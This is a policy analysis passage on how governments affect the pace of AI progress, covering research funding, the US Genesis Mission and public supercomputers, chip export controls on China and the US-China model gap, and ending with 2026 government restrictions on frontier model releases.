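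It is safer to calculate in dollars. Suppose the government adds $10 billion a year and each public dollar brings in one private dollar, a more generous assumption than the bottom row of the table. The extra $20 billion would be 2% of private AI investment. If it bought 2% more compute, and effective compute was already growing twelvefold a year, AI would reach each later level about three days sooner.

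Public research could have a much larger effect than this by producing new ideas. A published method that made all AI training 10% more efficient would be worth about two weeks on the same measure, and it might cost very little to discover. Average responses to past spending don't show how often such discoveries will happen, but they suggest that a research budget of this size is more likely to affect the frontier by funding work companies neglect than by paying for more of what they already do.

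The Chinese results are also hard to apply to frontier models. Facial recognition needs huge numbers of faces, and the police had pictures that companies could not get elsewhere. General-purpose models learn mostly from text and code that companies already have. Governments also hold unusual collections of health records and satellite images, and Beraja and colleagues mention these as areas where their findings might apply. But this data would probably improve medical or mapping systems more than the general abilities of the best models. The number of software releases also does not measure ability, since a company could register ten products based on the same algorithm.

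Gains for individual companies can also overstate the gain for a whole field. If a company with a government contract hires engineers away from a rival without one, its output rises and the rival's falls, but the industry may produce no more in total. This matters a great deal in frontier AI, where companies compete for the same researchers and chips.

Public money also takes time to have these effects. In the facial-recognition study, the companies with more data were about one commercial product ahead after one year and two ahead after three. The study of US states measured how private research responded over four to five years. On that schedule, research funding that began in January 2027 would have its full effect on private spending in 2031 or 2032, well after the mid-2028 date Kokotajlo forecast for an Automated Coder.

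## What governments have spent, and how much computing they own

Besides funding research, governments build computers, and for a long time theirs were the largest. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 newer chips and over 50 times the performance.

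### Who owns the machines

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues documented this change in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), using a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. Each system had to have AI chips on a single campus and, when it opened, at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system. The researchers found candidates in company announcements, the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers and records of well-known AI models, then searched for information on each system's chips, owner, location and opening date.

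Companies owned 40% of the computing power in the dataset in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell below 20%. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of public systems still grew 1.8-fold a year, but that of private systems grew 2.7-fold, so the ratio of private to public computing power rose by about half every year.

The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative, but the true private share could well be higher, because public laboratories usually announce their machines, while Google runs its own chips internally and publishes little about them.

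Newer data support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates from chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These records are incomplete too, and they compare chips by rated speed rather than by how useful they are in practice. But the remaining 29% includes xAI, the smaller cloud companies and nearly all of China's technology industry, so governments probably own well under a fifth of the total.

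Government agencies can rent time on many privately owned systems through cloud services, as easily as start-ups can. Renting saves the years it takes to build a data centre, but it provides little computing for the money, and when chips are scarce the agency competes with every other customer. For example, Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that Microsoft has promised government-backed researchers $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years. At $3 an hour for an H100, that would keep about 500 chips running for the three years.

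### The Genesis Mission

Those credits are for the Genesis Mission, the largest US government programme for AI in science. Its legal basis is Executive Order 14363 of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order puts the Energy Secretary in charge of the work and has the president's science adviser coordinate it. Tech Policy Press lists the mission's six priority fields as advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science, and semiconductors.

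An executive order can direct agencies but cannot give them new money, and a later president can revoke it. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the mission, therefore wants Congress to write it into law and increase science funding, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. Its success will be hard to judge because there is no standard measure of scientific productivity.

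The Genesis Mission's central product is the American Science and Security Platform, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. Officials showed it in a pre-recorded video in July 2026. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, a researcher signs in once, chooses a model through a "Model Access Gateway" and can start work without going through procurement. Private companies supply the platform's most capable models, while the government provides the data, scientific instruments, simulation software and a way to use them together.

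The Energy Department has made three main rounds of awards:

- In December 2025 it announced over $320 million, partly to begin building the platform, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).
- In July 2026 it selected 278 research projects, with about $250 million between them. The largest, on nuclear energy, gets $60 million over three years. The others average well under $1 million each.
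- In October 2026 it gave $159 million to 12 larger projects and selected six more small ones.

Universities lead 168 of the July projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. These projects were selected for negotiation, and the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) says the department may still cancel any of the selections. The July and October rounds total about $409 million, more than the $293 million offered in the original call for proposals. The department must have found more money or counted later years' budgets.

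The Genesis Mission also has its first new supercomputer, Lux, which opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026 with over 4,000 AMD chips (Amir 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal between AMD and the Energy Department (Roach 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). On paper, each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so Lux has roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. AMD keeps about half of the computing time, which leaves the mission with about 5,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

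### Where the $5 billion comes from

At the July summit the administration announced "more than $5 billion" for the mission, over twelve times what the project teams have been promised. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) calls this money "Federal commitments" and describes agencies contributing research awards, future funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities, but it doesn't break the total down by agency. Some agencies published their own figures, and the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) includes several of them. The Interior Department's figure comes from its *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission*.

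| Department or agency | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal year 2027 |
| Energy | Over $250 million | July 2026 awards |
| Defense | Over $200 million | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Interior | About $110 million | Fiscal years 2025 and 2026 |
| NASA | Over $100 million | "Next few years" |

These come to just under $2 billion, and two-thirds of that is Defense Department money for a fiscal year that began only in October 2026. The Interior Department's figure includes spending from fiscal 2025, which ended almost two months before the mission existed. The department also mentions about $405 million of continuing research and data collection. If other agencies counted similar work, much of the remaining $3 billion would be money the government would have spent anyway.

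Companies and other partners have separately promised $2.5 billion, up from about $800 million in July. Most of it is computing time, access to models and similar help. Google's contribution, for instance, is $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits. Such gifts cost a company less than their list price and add no chips to the world's supply.

### Gil's account, and the argument over research funds

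One year into the Genesis Mission, Gil told FedScoop that it was being carried out well but was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having". The administration had asked Congress for $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new Energy Department office to set up several AI supercomputers, but both chambers refused, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. The department is running on last year's budget until at least 11 December.

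Even the full $1.2 billion would have bought only about 38,000 H100-equivalents, one-fortieth of what Colossus 2 holds.

Scientists in other fields suspect that they are paying for the programme, and physicists told ScienceInsider they expected it to squeeze their budgets. Gil has disputed reports that the office is diverting research funds (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

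The complaint has some merit. According to the think tank IFP, most of the money for the early awards came from the Energy Department's regular appropriations, including money for work that its Office of Science was already funding. The 2027 budget request would also have cut the Office of Science's funding by 13%, or about $1.1 billion, while providing almost that much for AI supercomputers. AIP reports that the request would have ended funding for atmospheric system research and shifted some of the remaining environmental research towards AI and Genesis.

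But the administration had proposed cutting the Office of Science months before Trump signed the Genesis order. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Office of Science Budget in Brief* requested $7.09 billion, down from $8.24 billion, and Congress did not adopt the cut that year. The administration evidently wanted a smaller Office of Science with or without Genesis, so the two budget lines do not prove that one paid for the other. The evidence seems to support relabelling of existing work as part of Genesis more than outright diversion of money. In both cases, the amount of new money is smaller than the total awards suggest.

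### Frontier AI, or AI for science?

Gil thinks public discussion of Genesis focuses too much on AI. "It's AI for something — for science, for engineering," he told FedScoop in *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. The 12 large projects in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) fit that description. They include a simulated copy of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures, better ways to extract rare-earth elements and a system for running particle accelerators. Any of these could be valuable without making the best general-purpose models more capable.

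Some parts of the mission could indirectly help frontier AI development. One of its official challenges is to design more efficient chips, including for AI. The December awards also supported a consortium that develops scientific AI models, and in August the department started an initiative on open models. Companies might also find well-organised scientific data useful for training. However, new chip designs take years to reach data centres, and the July and October awards together are worth only three days of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

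Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, is more worried about what the government might stop funding. For decades, the National Science Foundation (NSF) supported research that contributed to today's AI, and Ramzanali thinks future advances may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as AI researchers. The administration's 2027 request would cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The cut is nearly twelve times the combined July and October awards. If Congress accepted it, the government could do less for AI's long-term progress than it did before Genesis started.

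### China, the Gulf and Europe

China has put far more public money into AI companies. The government venture funds that Beraja, Peng and colleagues studied had invested $184 billion in them by 2023, about 250 times the three rounds of Genesis awards. The comparison is loose because the Chinese figure covers more than two decades of buying shares in a broadly defined industry. In January 2025, Chinese state investors set up another national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion.

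China also steers new data centres towards eight regional hubs, under a national programme that began in 2022. Several of the hubs are in western provinces with cheap land and power. Companies such as Alibaba and Tencent still run much of the country's AI computing, and a shortage of advanced chips limits how much the hubs can contribute to frontier AI. In the dataset by Pilz and colleagues, China had 15% of AI supercomputing performance in early 2025 and the United States had about 75%.

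China's best-known public machine is LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. In June 2026 it became the first Chinese system since 2017 to lead the TOP500. It performs 2.2 quintillion operations a second on the ranking's standard test, ten times as many as Lux, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026). The US government owns the machines in second, third and fourth place.

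The ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity. Its test uses high-precision arithmetic, which suits weather and nuclear simulations, while AI training mostly uses less precise numbers. Entry is also voluntary, and companies with much larger AI systems often do not take part.

State-backed companies in the Gulf have the most ambitious plans. G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the government, is building a campus that should eventually draw 5 gigawatts, and American companies will help operate it. One part, Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, which plans to build up to 500 megawatts of AI data centres and announced a $10 billion partnership with AMD in 2025.

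Epoch AI roughly estimates that the complete Abu Dhabi campus will have 20 million H100-equivalents, more than the world had at the end of 2025. But the campus is not due to reach that size until 2030. If the world's capacity only doubled every year until then, the campus would hold about 4% of it.

The European Union has relied more on shared public machines. The JUPITER supercomputer, in the German town of Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, cost around €500 million and opened in 2025. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The fund is supposed to attract private investment too, and the gigafactories still had to be built when it was announced.

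| Project | State's role | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, United States | National laboratory, with AMD | Over 4,000 chips | Running since November 2026 |
| LineShine, China | National supercomputing centre | 2.2 exaflops on the TOP500 test | On the list since June 2026 |
| JUPITER, Germany | EU and German public funding | About 24,000 chips | Running since 2025 |
| HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia | Owned by the sovereign wealth fund | Up to 500 megawatts, beginning with 18,000 chips | Full size planned for 2030 |
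| UAE–US campus, Abu Dhabi | State-backed developer | 5 gigawatts | Full size planned for 2030 |
| Gigawatt campus, France | Mixed public and private | About 500,000 chips | Planned for 2028 |

The planned dates are from Epoch AI's 2025 list, and projects this large are often late. The three public machines already running are very small by industry standards, and all the projects large enough to matter to a frontier developer are partly or wholly commercial.

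### Permission instead of money

A government can also speed up construction by approving a project sooner, offering land or helping it connect to the grid. This help costs the government little but may allow billions of dollars of private investment to go ahead, so public spending figures don't show its effect.

Such help is most likely to relieve the constraint on electrical power. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if past trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of electricity. They think the industry can probably supply the chips and the money. No existing industrial site uses close to 9 gigawatts, though companies could avoid this problem by spreading a training run over several sites.

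It is less clear that federal permits held companies up. Most American data centres are on private land, and developers deal mainly with local authorities, state regulators and utilities. When xAI could not get enough grid power quickly for its first Memphis data centre, it brought in gas turbines, which needed a permit from the county health department. The July 2025 order to speed up federal permits would have done little for a project like that. It should help more with projects that affect protected wetlands, cross federal land or need long new power lines.

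The federal government has also been slow to get data centres built on its land. In April 2025 the Energy Department identified 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centres and hoped to have some operating by the end of 2027. It chose a developer for one of them, the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, only in July 2026. Construction usually takes two years, so a gigawatt-scale data centre would be unlikely to open there before mid-2028. Meanwhile, companies have opened several very large data centres on private land.

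The Gulf states are more plausibly removing a bottleneck, because their governments can supply land, energy and capital together, without years of local hearings. Whether this speeds up AI depends on whether chips or electricity are in short supply. If chips are the limit, every chip in Abu Dhabi is one that a company could have installed in Texas, so building in the Gulf mainly changes where the computing happens. If electricity is the limit, a new gigawatt in the Gulf adds to the world's total computing.

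### How much sooner?

Suppose the entire $5 billion for Genesis were new money and the government spent all of it on AI chips in one year. That would raise annual AI investment by about 0.5%. If compute grows fourfold a year:

log(1.005) ÷ log(4) ≈ 0.004 years, or a little over one day

The true figure is probably lower, since much of the $5 billion is neither new nor for computing.

A single permit could matter more. A gigawatt supports about 1.5 million H100-equivalents at the power use Epoch AI reports for Microsoft's Fairwater site. OpenAI was on course to have nearly 7 million by the end of 2026, so an extra gigawatt would increase its compute by about a fifth, or seven weeks of growth. OpenAI would need to have the chips ready, and the benefit would last only as long as the delay the government prevented, though the company would keep whatever it had learned or built in the meantime.

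Lux opened about seven months after forecasters brought their AGI dates forward in early 2026, so it cannot have contributed to the progress that changed their minds. The full Gulf campuses would open after several of the dates those forecasters now give. Older public programmes may have contributed much more, since companies built on decades of government-funded university research. Because such research can take years to affect AI, a deep cut to the NSF in 2027 might have no visible effect on the field until well into the 2030s.

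## Export controls as a test of slowing a rival

Governments use subsidies and faster permits to try to speed up AI at home. Since October 2022 the United States has also tried to slow AI down in China by restricting sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them. These export controls limit a measurable input to AI progress in a specific country from a known date. They should therefore be better evidence of how a government can affect the pace of progress than most spending programmes are.

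### How the controls work

An exporter needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell a restricted product to China. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the rules identify restricted chips by performance thresholds. They also cover chipmaking equipment, notably the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

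The main threshold is a score called total processing performance. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

A chip that scores 4,800 or more generally needs a licence. The original rules also depended on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but had slower links to other chips, and sold it legally in China for about a year.

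Chip controls reduce the computing power that Chinese companies can buy now. Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how quickly Chinese factories can replace imported chips, so their effect builds up over years.

The rules have changed often, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* recounts:

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Tighter |
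| October 2023 | It adds chips designed to fall just below the limits, and covers overseas companies with headquarters in China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licence requirement | Tighter on paper |
| April–July 2025 | The Trump administration blocks the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, then relents | Tighter, then looser |
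| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the worldwide requirement | Looser |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200, under licences that BIS starts issuing in spring 2026 | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad | Tighter |

The November rule closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. A supplier now needs a licence if a data centre anywhere abroad gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems and gives existing operators 90 days to get a licence. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers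 there might pass them on. Washington has also used export-control law against a domestic developer, requiring licences for foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

China also restricts the use of American chips. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a Reuters report that Chinese regulators told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Chinese policy therefore accounts for some of the Nvidia chips missing from Chinese data centres.

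### Why it is a poor experiment

A natural experiment compares a group affected by an event outside the researchers' control with a similar group that was not affected. The export controls affected China, but there is no similar, unaffected country to compare it with. Europe can buy Nvidia's chips freely, yet France's Mistral Medium 3 scored lower on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in May 2025 than DeepSeek's R1 had in January. European companies lack other things that Chinese developers have, so Europe's record does not show what China would have done with unlimited chips.

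Brookings points out that Chinese developers have less capital as well as fewer chips. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

The start date is also less clear than it looks, because chips last for years and companies could keep training on those they had bought before a ban. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1, the models that made it famous. Both came out more than a year after it became illegal to export the H800 to China.

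Smuggling and renting weakened the controls further. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) reports that in December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smuggling does happen, having long said there was no evidence of it. The observed effect of these leaky controls, which changed every few months, is probably smaller than the effect strict ones would have had.

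### China's computing gap

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, owns one of the country's largest AI data centres, in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its size from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat they could remove, and inferred that four buildings could power 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of the four showed signs of operating. They then used records of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

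Horinger's estimated capacity is about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2. If Epoch AI's dashboard is right that Colossus 2 has 1.5 million, Horinger has only about 5% of its capacity. Cottier and Bye think just two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

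Electricity does not seem to be what limits Horinger's computing capacity. At the power use Epoch AI reports for Microsoft's Fairwater site, 286 megawatts would support over 400,000 H100-equivalents, about four times what Horinger will probably have once all four buildings are running.

A country's largest site is a poor measure of its total computing power, though, and estimates of China's total vary widely. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad in large clusters and that rented chips make up roughly a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of about 6 million. IFP puts the rented amount at about 1 million this year, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), and the foreign share at 23%, which implies a total of 4.3 million. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* also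 attributes to IFP a total of only 1.7 million, which does not fit the other two numbers and may cover only part of the supply.

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continues through 2026, the world will end the year with the equivalent of about 53 million H100 chips, and China will have roughly a tenth of that capacity.

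China's own factories are further behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei is on course to produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Chinese factories also make many defective chips. Heffernan cites an estimate that only 26% of the chips from the leading Chinese foundry's 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC.

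From December 2025 to May 2026, the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. By March 2026, Huawei had sold enough of its main AI chip, the 910C, to equal about 690,000 Nvidia H100s. An Nvidia H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so if most of the approved chips were H200s and all of them arrived, they would provide more computing power than all of those 910Cs. Approval does not guarantee delivery, but one decision to loosen the controls could plausibly give China more computing power than several years of its own chipmaking.

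### The gap between the best models

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese data centres are. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 have reached a given score on its Capabilities Index an average of seven months after American ones, with a range of four to 14 months.

In 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on the questions. CAISI converts the results to a single scale on which 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. It later did a preliminary comparison for Kimi K3, a newer model by the Chinese company Moonshot,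 but based its estimate of K3's cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

The most recent figure, from late 2026, comes from 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which puts the gap at six and a half months across dozens of tests. The true gap may be larger, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for this.

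Some reports in 2026 made the gap between American and Chinese AI seem nearly closed. Stanford's AI Index found the best American model ahead by just 2.7% in March, as MeriTalk reported. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record-low 6% in July, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. After K3 came out, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

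These percentages are hard to interpret because a small difference in score can take a long time to make up. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on the Capabilities Index. That is only about 5% of the leading score, but it equals seven months of progress at the index's usual rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI measured the actual lag at four months, so even a gap in months depends on how quickly the leading models have recently improved.

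### What Chinese developers say and do

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, said the chance was below 20% that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years. He said serving customers used most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) describes a similar mood across the industry.

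Developers' actions are consistent with the shortage they describe, though they might exaggerate it to explain poor results or win state support. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without action. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported in September that Huawei had postponed foreign sales of its AI systems because it could not meet demand in China. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that since the November rule, several Chinese laboratories have started planning a year or more between releases instead of six months.

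Chinese companies have meanwhile found more uses for domestic chips. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) says DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If both accounts are right, Chinese hardware can support training near the frontier, though perhaps at a higher cost. But an analysis by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, cited by ChinaTalk, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories relied on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can get only by renting or smuggling them.

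### Do the controls slow China down or speed it up?

The case that they slow China down starts from the computing gap. IFP estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad, and that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the usual formula gives the same answer:

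log(16) ÷ log(12) ≈ 1.1 years, or 13 months

The measured gap is about half that. IFP attributes the difference of about six and a half months to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. In one case it counted 151 million exchanges between its models and a campaign it linked to Alibaba. Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but IFP's estimate of a 13-month gap without distillation is within that range.

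The 13 months are not all due to export controls, since Chinese companies also have less money. As an illustration, suppose that China could buy any chip it wanted and that only the difference in spending remained. Alibaba's $53 billion over three years is about $18 billion a year, so Microsoft spends roughly 4.5 times as much:

log(4.5) ÷ log(12) ≈ 0.6 years, or 7 months

The controls would then account for the other six months. If distillation recovers half of any lead, the controls add about three months to the gap between released models. This split is very rough. Chinese companies might invest much more if they could buy better chips, in which case the controls' share would be larger.

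Others think the controls backfire. Jensen Huang argues that tighter rules only push China towards self-reliance, and that it would be better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. A Brookings article cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because engineers have had to learn to do more with less computing power. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links this shortage to the efficient open models that have spread around the world. The controls have no further effect on such a model once it is public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that they may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

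R1 was efficient. In Epoch AI's data, it scores about the same as xAI's Grok 3, which came out a month later and used nearly 90 times as much training compute. But OpenAI, which had no trouble buying chips, matched that score in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, using about as much compute as R1. Efficient training evidently does not require a chip shortage, although OpenAI may have learned from DeepSeek's published methods. ChinaTalk also cites an argument by Epoch AI's Anson Ho that laboratories with little compute have no obvious advantage in finding better algorithms, because they can run fewer experiments.

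The claim about chipmaking is harder to dismiss. The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but Chinese developers had little reason to use Chinese chips. According to Epoch AI, they prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. The controls made Nvidia's chips scarce, which gave Huawei customers who might otherwise never have bothered to get its chips working.

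Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* shows how much depends on this. It projects the ratio of American computing capacity to the total available to Chinese firms in 2030, under looser or tighter controls and with slow or fast growth in Chinese chipmaking:

| | Slow growth in Chinese chipmaking | Fast growth in Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Tighter controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

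If Chinese chipmaking grows at the same rate either way, tighter controls widen the gap. But if tighter controls cause the fast growth, the relevant comparison is between looser controls with slow growth and tighter controls with fast growth. Both give a ratio of 5 to 1, so the controls would have gained the United States nothing by 2030. They would still have helped in the meantime, since Rhodium expects strict enforcement to raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12.

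### What would settle the argument

No study seems to have estimated the causal effect of the controls on the pace of Chinese AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites research by the Center for Strategic and International Studies that found no harm to innovation at thirty firms, but that research was about the controls' effect on the semiconductor industry, not on Chinese AI. The estimates of delay in months come from models of how compute affects AI capability. Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China starts in 2023, so there is no measurement of the gap before the controls.

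The loosening of controls in 2026 partly tested whether they sustain Huawei. If they do, letting H200s into China should have reduced demand for Huawei's chips. Yet Huawei still could not meet Chinese demand in September, months after the licences began. This suggests that memory and factory yields now limit Huawei's growth more than demand does, so keeping Nvidia out would do little to speed that growth. The test is less clear because Beijing's ban on foreign chips in state-funded projects guarantees Huawei some customers anyway.

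The November rule should provide a better test. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops delays China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Its headline estimate of a six-month delay therefore requires the rule to stop roughly half. If it does, and Chinese models fall further behind, that would be evidence that the controls work. If Chinese models keep up with less compute, the argument about efficiency would look much stronger.

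Anthropic and OpenAI are making distillation harder at the same time, so a wider gap in 2028 could result from either policy. Anthropic says its early evidence shows distillers obtaining 90–99% less data. To separate the policies' effects, one could compare laboratories that relied heavily on rented chips with those that did not, or check whether Chinese models fall behind most in agentic coding, where distillation seems to have helped them most.

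### The world frontier

Americans have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, so slowing Chinese developers does not directly slow the frontier. Epoch AI reports that the best score on the Capabilities Index started rising 90% faster around April 2024, after the controls began, and links the speedup to reasoning models and reinforcement learning rather than to government action.

The controls could speed up the frontier slightly by leaving more chips for American companies. If those companies had bought the 900,000 chips approved for China, the gain would be less than a week of growth if spread across the world's supply, or about a month if OpenAI got them all. Efficient methods developed in China could also speed it up, since American companies can apply them to far more chips. But the controls could also slow the frontier, because Nvidia lost sales and the world may have missed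 discoveries that better-equipped Chinese researchers would have made. None of these effects looks large next to the growth in private investment.

Chip controls could have a larger effect through American policy. IFP recommends tighter controls partly to give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. If the government used a longer lead to slow its own companies, the controls would also have helped slow the frontier.

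### Forecasts after DeepSeek

R1's release in January 2025 changed opinions much more than it changed the measured gap. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment. A few months later, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but expected the United States to keep its advantage in total compute. It was right about compute but wrong about models, at least on the Capabilities Index, where the best Chinese model finished 2025 almost nine points behind.

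The AI Futures Project expected China to stay three to six months behind America despite having a fifth of its compute. The project's *Why America Wins* explains that the lead depends on how much compute a single project can use, and that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's total while OpenAI had 5–10%. China could therefore narrow the gap by pooling its chips. Without that pooling, distillation may have kept the gap close to the forecast.

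Most other evidence about changed views is anecdotal. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington never got over the shock of R1 and still expect China to catch up, even though evaluations have consistently put it months behind. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

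## Government control of model releases in 2026

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier, and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a launch. There is no earlier case of the US government intervening so directly with frontier AI companies.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, for selected organisations only |
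| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on reviewing frontier models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic withdraws them |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
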